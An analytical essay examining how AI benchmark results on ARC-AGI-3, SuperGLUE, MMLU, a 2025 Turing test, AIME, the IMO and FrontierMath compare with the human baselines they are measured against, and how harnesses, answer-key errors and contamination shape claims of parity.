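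Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help much with clocks. On the older leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 11.1%. The two differ in other ways, but the result suggests that models have trouble seeing the hands rather than working out the time. The Decoder offers two possible reasons: unusual clock designs may be rare in training data, and a clock face is hard to put into words. The clock images are mostly private, which makes contamination less likely. In early 2026, the best systems nearly matched the top students on MMMU but misread about half of these clocks, so a verdict on parity in "visual reasoning" depends on which test is used.

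### ARC-AGI's puzzles and games

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test reasoning that depends as little as possible on prior knowledge or practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The test-taker works out the rule behind the change and applies it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules interact or apply in several steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) puts the average time people take on a puzzle at about 30 seconds in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

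Two people took the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. The ARC Prize Foundation recruited more than 400 members of the public to test ARC-AGI-2. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept it only if at least two solved it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is based on this rule. A puzzle could qualify even if eight out of ten people failed it, and an average person would score well below 100%.

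The foundation believes that models have been trained extensively on such puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Keeping the test puzzles private offers little protection if they closely resemble the public ones, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those.

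ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use what they learn on later, harder levels. Twenty-five games are public. The foundation holds back 55 to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition.

To find games that people can manage, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and had them try 414 candidate games. (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a separate account by ARC Prize, puts the number of people at 458.) Participants got a fixed fee of $115 to $140 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. At least ten people who had never seen the game tried each public one, and at least two had to finish it.

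In the published results for the 25 public games, individual players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Some of those who failed might have succeeded with more time, since testers asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game. The games held back for testing are harder for both people and AI, so the share of successful attempts there is probably lower.

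A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many moves it needs. If it completes a level in *a* moves and the human baseline is *h*, the level score is

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

With a baseline of 10 moves, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels carry more weight, so a system that completes four levels of a five-level game can get at most 10/15 of the marks, or 67%. Only moves in the game count. A system can think for as long as it likes before each one. (The formula printed in the ARC-AGI-3 paper squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum.)

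The baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the middle two counts if an even number of people completed it. This excludes everyone who got stuck, so a system that scores 100% has matched a typical successful player, who does better than the typical player overall. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public game records that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI had just scored badly on the test and had an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible when most attempts end before the last level.

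### Seeing or reasoning

People taking the ARC-AGI tests see coloured squares, but models usually receive the grid as text, with one number per cell. One frame of ARC-AGI-3 becomes 4,096 numbers. A person can see at a glance that one square is directly above another, whereas a model has to connect two numbers that are a row apart in the text.

The foundation intends ARC-AGI-3 to test reasoning, not perception, and argues that the input format doesn't hold models back. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University, though it received the grids as numbers in the same format both times. This shows that the model could get the information it needed from the numbers. But the harness let the model run Python code on its record of the game, so the code may have done some of what people do by sight.

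Changing the format can make a large difference. When Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, replaced the text with images in the official test program, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.33% to 47.32%. But when they gave the same model a full record of past frames, with tools for looking back at them, it scored about as well with text as with images. This suggests that its low score with text was not simply due to being unable to see the board.

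The images probably helped partly by saving space. A text frame takes up about 4,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text, while an image takes up about 308. The official program discards the oldest messages when the conversation gets too long, so a model that receives images may be able to keep much more of the game's history. If so, some of what looked like poor visual perception was caused by the loss of earlier messages.

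Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues the opposite, that perception rather than planning limits models on ARC-AGI-3. Given the grid as numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 moves on the first level of one game and never finished it. Given an image, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. With a description of the scene and the ability to run code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people. This was a single trial on one level. On a harder level, the model succeeded only after a briefing on what each object did and how the game worked. Working that out is most of the challenge in ARC-AGI-3, so the briefing helped with much more than perception.

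The official ARC-AGI-3 test mixes reading a grid, remembering earlier moves and working out rules, so it is weak evidence about sight. GPT-5.4 High was the best clock reader in the AI Index figures but scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 also wouldn't show that a model can read a clock.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games that it reserves for commercial models. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

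The dispute behind the two harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the same set. OpenAI found that the official harness, now called the Standard harness, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and the brief notes it had written, but it lost the oldest moves as the game went on. OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

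According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it scores models with a standard setup, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons between them are fair. It also tested Astra with its Provider Adapter harness, which includes those settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

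| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous numbers come from different rows as well as different columns. At maximum effort, the change of harness is worth 36 points, and at high effort it is worth 45. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scores at least 96.7% whatever the setting. On the Standard harness, extra reasoning mostly helps, probably because the model has to rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes at every move. (The low setting did worse than none at all, which ARC Prize doesn't explain.)

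The like-for-like comparison between the models is 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a very large gain of about 55 points. Many reports instead compare 99.9% with 7.8%, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this.

The Provider Adapter is a better choice than the Standard harness for comparing Astra with people, because it gives the model something closer to ordinary human memory. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago and don't have to start each move from a page of notes. The adapter is a general feature that any customer can use, and it gives no advice about the games. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness. That may be a reasonable demand, but the human players never had to meet it. The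 adapter's one drawback as a test condition is that ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves, so outsiders can't check what the model is carrying forward.

The 99.9% score therefore supports a narrow claim of parity, that on games of this kind, with its developer's memory features, Astra needs no more moves than a typical person who succeeds. In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, it beat the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Since people finished only 42% of their attempts at the easier public games, Astra is also far more likely than a typical player to finish a game.

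The claim covers moves, not cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the test. That is fair for the Provider Adapter, but the model's score on the Standard harness still has room to improve. ARC Prize describes the games as closed-ended and predictable, and explicitly does not claim that Astra is AGI.

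Astra's 62.7% falls short of parity by ARC Prize's own standard, but it isn't the share of games that Astra solved. A system that completed every level with 26% more moves than the baseline would get about this score, and so would one that matched the baseline exactly but got stuck before the later levels of many games. The score also doesn't show that Astra plays worse than the average person, since OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored only 48%, on easier games. A direct comparison would need the average human score on the 55 games that Astra played, which ARC Prize hasn't published.

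Harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 produce even higher scores, usually on the public games. Han and colleagues' VISTA harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 40.68% to 100%, with 57.4% fewer moves than the human baseline. VISTA stores every past frame as an image and lets the model zoom in on any of them. The foundation doesn't count such results as progress towards AGI, because designers can study the public games. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Gains from a harness can also transfer poorly. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another, which the harness's designers hadn't seen.

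Banwait's own system shows a similar drop, from an average of 63.5% per game in its better public run to 16.53% on the hidden competition games, although the two figures are calculated slightly differently. VISTA's score may drop less, since the system contains little that is specific to these games and also helped on three other visual tests, but Han and colleagues report no result on the games ARC Prize holds back.

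Tools also complicate comparisons with people. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra built a route-finder, a combat solver and a program to predict the patrols. The human players could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Claiming parity for that combination would require testing people with the same tools.

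## Testing English understanding against people

The AI Index chart includes three tests of English: SQuAD 2.0, SuperGLUE and MMLU. The best systems have passed the human figure on all three, and researchers now compare new models on harder tests. The old results still matter because they are the basis for many claims that AI understands English as well as people do. The three human figures mean quite different things.

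### Three tests and their human figures

In SQuAD 2.0, the test-taker reads a Wikipedia paragraph and a question about it, then either marks the words that answer the question or says that the paragraph contains no answer. Suppose the paragraph states that a bridge opened in 1932 and that the council widened it in 1958. The answer to "When did the bridge open?" is "1932". The paragraph doesn't answer "When did the council repaint the bridge?", although a test-taker could mistake either date for the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced the test in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had crowd workers write more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that looked like answerable ones.

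The human score on SQuAD 2.0 combines several people's answers, because researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question from workers and took the most common one as the human answer. The workers had about a minute per question and earned $10.50 an hour. These details come from *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), a critique of human scores in language testing. When it was written, people had fallen to 30th place on the test's public ranking, 4.1 percentage points behind the best system.

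Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built *SuperGLUE* because models had overtaken non-expert people on its predecessor, GLUE, little more than a year after its release. SuperGLUE has ten tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In another task, the test-taker reads a short passage and answers a yes/no question. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the question is "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel". For six of the ten tasks, the human score is the majority answer of five crowd workers on 100 questions. The other four scores come from earlier studies, which used their own methods. By 2023 people ranked eighth overall, and at least one leading system beat them on six of the ten tasks.

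MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A computer security question reads, "Three of the following are classic security properties; which one is not?" The options are confidentiality, availability, correctness and integrity, and the right answer is correctness. The English is easy, so the question mostly tests whether someone has studied the subject.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, gives two human figures. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate, not a measured score. For questions from real exams with published results, the researchers used the 95th-percentile score, which was about 87% for the American medical licensing exams. For other questions, they made an educated guess. The estimate therefore describes a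 hypothetical panel with a strong candidate for each of the 57 subjects, and no single person could match it across all of them. This expert estimate is presumably the human baseline that Stanford HAI says models had reached by early 2026.

For broad knowledge, Stanford HAI now reports results on MMLU-Pro, a 2024 revision of MMLU with over 12,000 questions and ten answer options instead of four. Models typically score 16% to 33% lower on it than on MMLU. But the top 15 models were all above 87% by early 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 91.2%, so MMLU-Pro is close to saturation too. For open-ended answers, the chapter uses Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Stanford HAI gives no human score for MMLU-Pro or Arena, so these results show which model is ahead but not whether any model matches people.

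### "Superhuman" scores

Declerck and colleagues argue that the comparisons on SQuAD and SuperGLUE were unfair to people. On almost every SuperGLUE task, systems answered the whole test, while people answered only a small sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, people answered 100 questions, or about 3% of the test. They scored 89.0%, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. With a sample that small, the human score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 points either way, so the 3.4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

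Poor pay may also have lowered the human scores. On ReCoRD, a reading task, people scored 91.7 and the best system 96.4, and the workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On MultiRC, another reading task, people scored 81.8 and the best system 89.6, but the workers' pay is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that better-paid workers would have done better, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

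Some of the methods raised the human scores, however. If five workers each answer 80% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent, their majority answer is right about 94% of the time. The human score of 93.6% on the task about whether one sentence follows from another came from such a vote, so a typical worker probably scored lower. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, researchers averaged individual scores. People got 80.0% on that task and still beat every leading system. "Human performance" in the overall ranking therefore combines scores from majority votes with averages of individual scores.

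Errors in the answer key are harder to correct for. The official answer to the question about shower gel is that washing your hair with it is bad, which contradicts the passage. A careful reader loses a point, but a system may gain it because it has trained on many similar items and can learn patterns that predict the official answer without understanding the passage.

The systems with "superhuman" scores had trained specifically for these tasks. ChatGPT, which had not, scored 86.8% on BoolQ in early 2023, just below people. On COPA, where the test-taker picks the more plausible of two alternatives, it scored 58.0% and people scored 100%. These scores are out of date, because today's chatbots are much stronger, but they suggest that practice on the test format accounted for much of the specialised systems' lead. The crowd workers they were compared with had practised on about 30 questions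 per task. The rankings supported the modest claim that specialised systems could match small groups of lightly trained crowd workers on these kinds of question.

### Surface cues and adversarial questions

SQuAD 1.1, the previous version, had only questions whose answers were in the paragraph, so a system could do well by finding a phrase of the right type near words from the question. For example, if asked when the council widened the bridge, it could look for a date near "council" and answer "1958". With the same shortcut, it would also answer "1958" if asked when the council repainted the bridge, even though there is nothing about repainting in the paragraph.

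SQuAD 2.0 added unanswerable questions, which exposed the shortcut. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that a strong system's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 86% on SQuAD 1.1 but only 66% on SQuAD 2.0. Some of the drop may come from having to recognise when a question has no answer, which SQuAD 1.1 never required. Even so, later systems soon passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0.

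MMLU has its own cues, such as the option "All of the above." Many models tend to choose it whenever it appears, and outside econometrics it is usually right, so they do unusually well on some of the harder questions. A tester could check for this by rewriting some of those questions so that one of the listed statements is false. Models and people who understand the subject would change their answers.

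Some projects go further and have people study a model's answers, then write questions to exploit its weaknesses. On one such test, with questions about pictures, models scored far below people. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses but can exaggerate the gap between models and people, because the writers search harder for questions that the model gets wrong than for questions that people get wrong. Declerck and colleagues also warn that writers may concentrate on rare cases or on a few weaknesses of one model. A fair comparison needs altered questions chosen without knowing how either side will answer.

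### Faulty questions and the 42% figure

The invalid-question rates in the AI Index, the highest of which is 42%, for the mathematics test GSM8K, come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The numbers aren't error rates for the whole tests, and they appear not to be percentages.

Truong and colleagues collected the answers of between 40 and 91 models on each of nine tests. They assumed that a model's total score captures everything the test measures about its ability. Under that assumption, and if a model's answers are otherwise independent, its probability of answering question *j* correctly is

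σ(θ − *z*ⱼ),

where θ is the model's ability, *z*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A stronger model should then have a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. If strong models miss a question that weak models answer correctly, the question may be faulty. Reviewers, most of them experts in the subject, read the 50 most suspicious questions in each test. Precision@50, the label on the AI Index chart's axis, is the share of those 50 that the reviewers confirmed as faulty.

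In the original chart, the number beside each bar is a count of faulty questions. *fantastic bugs*, Stanford AI Lab's summary of the research, also says this. The AI Index seems to have reprinted the counts with percent signs. Its figures of 9%, 23% and 31% are impossible, because each of the 50 questions is worth 2% and every percentage must therefore be even. If the GSM8K figure is a count, 42 out of 50 is 84%, which matches the highest precision in the paper.

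| Test | Confirmed faulty among the 50 most suspicious | Share of those 50 | Minimum share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42 | 84% | 4.2% of 997 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 31 | 62% | 5.5% of 565 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 23 | 46% | 2.3% of 998 |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 9 | 18% | 0.2% of 5,693 |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 2 | 4% | 0.7% of 271 |

The last column gives only minimum figures, because the reviewers did not read the remaining questions. For GSM8K as a whole, the rate depends on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier review for a rate of about 5%, but the labels they take from it mark 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. When people inspected the first 100 questions, they found about 30 faulty. In roughly 28 of those, the question and official answer were fine, but the scoring program had rejected correct responses, such as "$7.00"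 where it expected "$7".

A Stanford University news item (2025) reports that as many as one in twenty *benchmarks* are invalid, but the researchers examined only nine benchmarks. The figure probably refers to the 5% of questions in GSM8K that are invalid.

Faulty answer keys limit the score that a knowledgeable test-taker can reach. For the security question above, MMLU's official answer is availability, so anyone who correctly chooses correctness loses the point. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a person who knows everything scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must have reproduced some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it saw the test during training. (Contamination of this kind is a particular worry in mathematics.)

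Errors in the answer key can reverse a comparison. Suppose 50 of 1,000 official answers are wrong. An expert who knows 98% of the material gets about 931 of the other 950 questions right but is marked wrong on almost all of those 50, for a score of 93%. A model that knows 95% of the material gets about 902 of the 950 right. If it has also learned 40 of the wrong official answers, it scores 94% and appears to beat the expert.

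Faulty questions can also lower models' scores. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the earlier review corrected the test, and second afterwards. When nearly every model scores close to the maximum, a few bad questions can determine the ranking. On MMLU, errors in the answer key probably lower models' scores more than the human figure, because much of the expert estimate comes from real exams, whose official answers were presumably correct.

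Truong and colleagues' method finds bad questions with little effort, but it relies on the models' own answers. If stronger models have memorised a wrong answer and weaker ones haven't, the question looks sound, so the method is likely to miss the errors that raise models' scores most. It also assumes that a test measures a single ability, which is doubtful for a test that combines chemistry with foreign policy, since a model could be good at one and bad at the other. A tester should have specialists check a random sample of questions as well as the ones the method flags.

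### The 2025 Turing test

An open conversation has no answer key or fixed questions to memorise. In the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, as either a judge or a human witness. The judge messaged the person and the machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of only eight messages.

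| System | Share of games in which the judge chose the AI as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually writes fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. All the language models, with or without the persona, received recent news and details such as the local time. The software delayed their messages to imitate typing.

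Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of its games and the real person in the other 27%, since they had to choose one of the two. The 67% sometimes given for people comes from a different experiment. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to one partner and said whether it was human. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports similar results from an earlier public test, with 49.7% for the best version of GPT-4 and 66% for people. In both experiments the model fell well short of the human rate, even though judges were close to evenly split on whether it was human.

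In the 2025 test, GPT-4.5 won 69% of its games with undergraduates and 76% with Prolific workers, both significantly more than half. The evidence that LLaMa also passed is weaker. It won 49 of its 108 games with undergraduates, or 45%, which Jones and Bergen count as a pass because it is not significantly below 50%. The 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so LLaMa could be well below parity, and it would fail a test with a margin of ten points. Jones and Bergen recognise the problem with relying on a non-significant difference, and they included ELIZA to check that judges were not just guessing. Judges identified the person in most of ELIZA's games, but this does not reduce the uncertainty about LLaMa's win rate.

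A perfect imitation of the human witnesses would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won far more, so it matched the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did. This shows great skill at imitation, at least in short chats with strangers, but also that the judges' idea was inaccurate. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

The result is much weaker evidence of understanding. The persona changed GPT-4.5's manner, but presumably not how well it understood English, and the model's success rate doubled from 36% to 73%. GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, which follows simple rules and would do very badly at answering questions about a paragraph. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their decisions, they most often mentioned the style of the language.

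Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model has to seem more human than a real person in every game it wins. They are right that it must at least follow the conversation and give relevant replies, but eight messages of small talk don't require much more, and a judge who never asks a hard question can't find out whether the model could answer one. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a measure of how humanlike a system is, not a direct test of intelligence. They suggest longer conversations, expert judges and rewards for correct decisions. To test understanding, both witnesses could also read a document and answer the judge's questions about it, and a second group could mark the answers for accuracy without knowing who wrote them.

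## Testing competition mathematics against people

Contest mathematics avoids one weakness of the Turing test, because a solution is right or wrong whatever the judge thinks of its style. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because there are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows.

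The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the official answer, accepting equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. The program checks only the final answer, so a model that solved the problem properly and one that guessed correctly would get the same score.

### Six students and 20 problems

The human scores on MATH come from six university students, who had an hour to do the same 20 random problems by hand.

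| Student | Correct out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes mathematics | 8 | 40% |
| Is ambivalent about it | 13 | 65% |
| Likes it | 14 | 70% |
| Likes it | 15 | 75% |
| Competed several times in the American olympiad | 18 | 90% |
| Won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 | 90% |

A model that scored 80% would score higher than four of the six students and the group's 72% average, but lower than both contest veterans. "Human level" on MATH can therefore mean anything from 40% to 90%, or even 100%, which Hendrycks and colleagues think an expert could in theory score with enough time. The medallist's two errors were arithmetic slips, so a calculator might have prevented them.

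Using the medallist as the baseline would also leave it unclear whether the model had reached parity. A medallist who solves 18 out of 20 problems could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so a model that scored 85% on the whole test might be better or worse than the medallist.

This hardly mattered in 2021, because the best model scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend at the time continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. They thought this impractical and said that large gains would require new algorithms. Models have since scored far above 40%, and MATH is now largely saturated.

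### AIME and newly held contests

The hardest problems in MATH include those from AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Students qualify for AIME through easier contests, and the best of them go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). AIME has two versions a year with 15 questions each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can mark these answers easily, and a blind guess has almost no chance of being right.

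AIME's weakness as an AI test is that its problems and solutions soon spread across the internet and may end up in a model's training data. A developer can also contaminate the test without training on it, by choosing between versions of a model based on their scores on last year's AIME.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, looked for contamination, the presence of test problems in training data, by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Because the 2025 exam might have been harder, they used students' results to correct for difficulty. For example, a model that matches the 90th-percentile student on one exam should also be near the 90th percentile on the other. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent tournament,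 probably because its problems appear less often in training data.

To reduce the chance that models have already seen the problems, Balunovic and colleagues test them within a few days of a contest, average four attempts at each question, and flag any model released after the contest. But new contests can reuse old ideas. The researchers found problems similar to eight of the 30 from AIME 2025 online, compared with one of the 30 from HMMT. Most were among the easier problems, and the researchers don't think they affected the overall results.

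In 2025 the leading models outscored the top 1% of the pupils who took part:

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 67.5% |
| Top 1% of participants | 84.4% | 66.8% |

This is a demanding baseline, especially for AIME, where every entrant had already qualified through another contest. But all three models came out months after the contests were held in February, so the problems could have been in their training data, which MathArena was meant to prevent. I doubt that contamination explains a lead of more than 20 points on HMMT, but it could matter for smaller gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is level with the top pupils but might fall behind them on new problems.

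The remaining errors were partly due to inconsistency. In Epoch AI's analysis of the MathArena results, GPT-5 scored 78% on the harder half of the HMMT problems but solved all but one at least once.

The best AI systems now score close to the maximum on answer-only contests. LLM Reference's *AIME 2026*, a score tracker, lists a best result of 99.2% from June 2026. The tracker doesn't record who ran the test or which harness they used, so the result can't support a careful claim of parity. It does fit Balunovic and colleagues' prediction that such contests might be saturated by 2026.

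### Proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants have to prove their answers. Each country sends up to six pupils, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, with partial credit for incomplete proofs. The contest gives AI testers an unusually good human baseline because hundreds of highly motivated people try the same new problems under the same conditions, and the organisers publish every score.

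Models that did very well on final answers did much worse on proofs. Balunovic and colleagues gave six models the 2025 IMO problems. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose one through a knockout tournament in which it judged them against each other. Two human experts marked the chosen proof. GPT-5 came first with 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal, and one of the markers estimated that the scores would have been below 10% without the tournament. Grok 4 had averaged 90.4% on the answer-only contests but got 5 points here, often because it gave an answer with almost no explanation. IMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so having to write proofs accounts for only part of the drop.

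Google DeepMind had done far better that summer with an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think that wasn't yet on sale. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. A year earlier, Google's systems had taken two to three days to score 28 points, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first.

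The time limit does not fully restrict how much computing Deep Think can use, because the system explores many possible solutions in parallel, and more hardware allows more attempts in the same four and a half hours. Luong and Lockhart do not disclose how much hardware they used. They also gave the system a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on the IMO, which seems fair, since pupils train for the contest with past problems and coaches.

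Several companies have claimed medal-level scores since then, with very different amounts of outside checking.

| System | Claimed score | Who marked it | Computing used | Confirmed by the organisers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 35 | IMO coordinators, with the pupils' criteria | Amount undisclosed; within the time limit | Yes, by the IMO's president |
| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | 35 | Reportedly outside the official process | Amount not reported | No confirmation reported |
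| Huawei's Celia, 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports | Amount not reported; there was a submission deadline | No statement quoted |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company | Amount not reported; there was a submission deadline | No statement quoted |
| Four models tested by an investor, 2026 | 42 each | AI agents, according to one report | Amount not reported | No |

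The organisers confirmed Gemini's score by checking its proofs, but they did not examine the system or how Google ran it. They can therefore vouch that the solutions are correct, but not that the model produced them unaided. OpenAI's score lacks the organisers' confirmation. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* cites a report that the company never entered the official process.

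The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP story, reports the perfect scores of 2026. Companies received the problems after the pupils had finished and had to return solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu says it allowed no human help and that the organisers graded its solutions. This may well be true, but the article doesn't quote the organisers, whereas in 2025 the IMO's president publicly confirmed Google's result.

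The investor Deedy Das ran the problems through models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said that all four got full marks. According to *Premieră mondială* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, the markers were AI agents based on Claude, so the Anthropic model's work was probably marked by a closely related model. AI markers are known to favour their own output. Intelligibberish's blog post *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* mentions this bias while reporting GPT-5.4's high score on the proofs in that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The post is also weak evidence, but if the score is about right, models on general sale caught up quickly after 2025.

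The score needed for a gold medal also changes from year to year, because the organisers set the boundaries according to how the contestants did. Gemini's 35 points only just reached gold in 2025, while the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the 2026 boundary as 29. A system's score and the number of people who achieved it are more informative than the medal.

A system that gets full marks ties with seven of the 666 contestants in 2026, or about the top 1%. The British team's results give an idea of how hard that was. The team came equal eighth out of 117, and all six members fully solved problems 1 and 4. Only Alex Chui, who got full marks, solved problems 3 and 6. The other five scored 0 or 1 on each of those problems.

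If Xiaohongshu's account of the official grading is accurate, its model matched the best school-age contestants on these six problems in 2026. The contest can't show whether the model was better, since the maximum score is 42.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI made FrontierMath much harder than school contests. Mathematicians wrote its problems, most of which are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take days. Tier 4 is the most difficult part and contains research-level problems.

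The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The other models in its comparison scored between 73.2% (Claude Opus 5) and 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1). Epoch AI normally scores models only on the 41 private problems, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 of them.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After people checked the flags, the share rose to 42%. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

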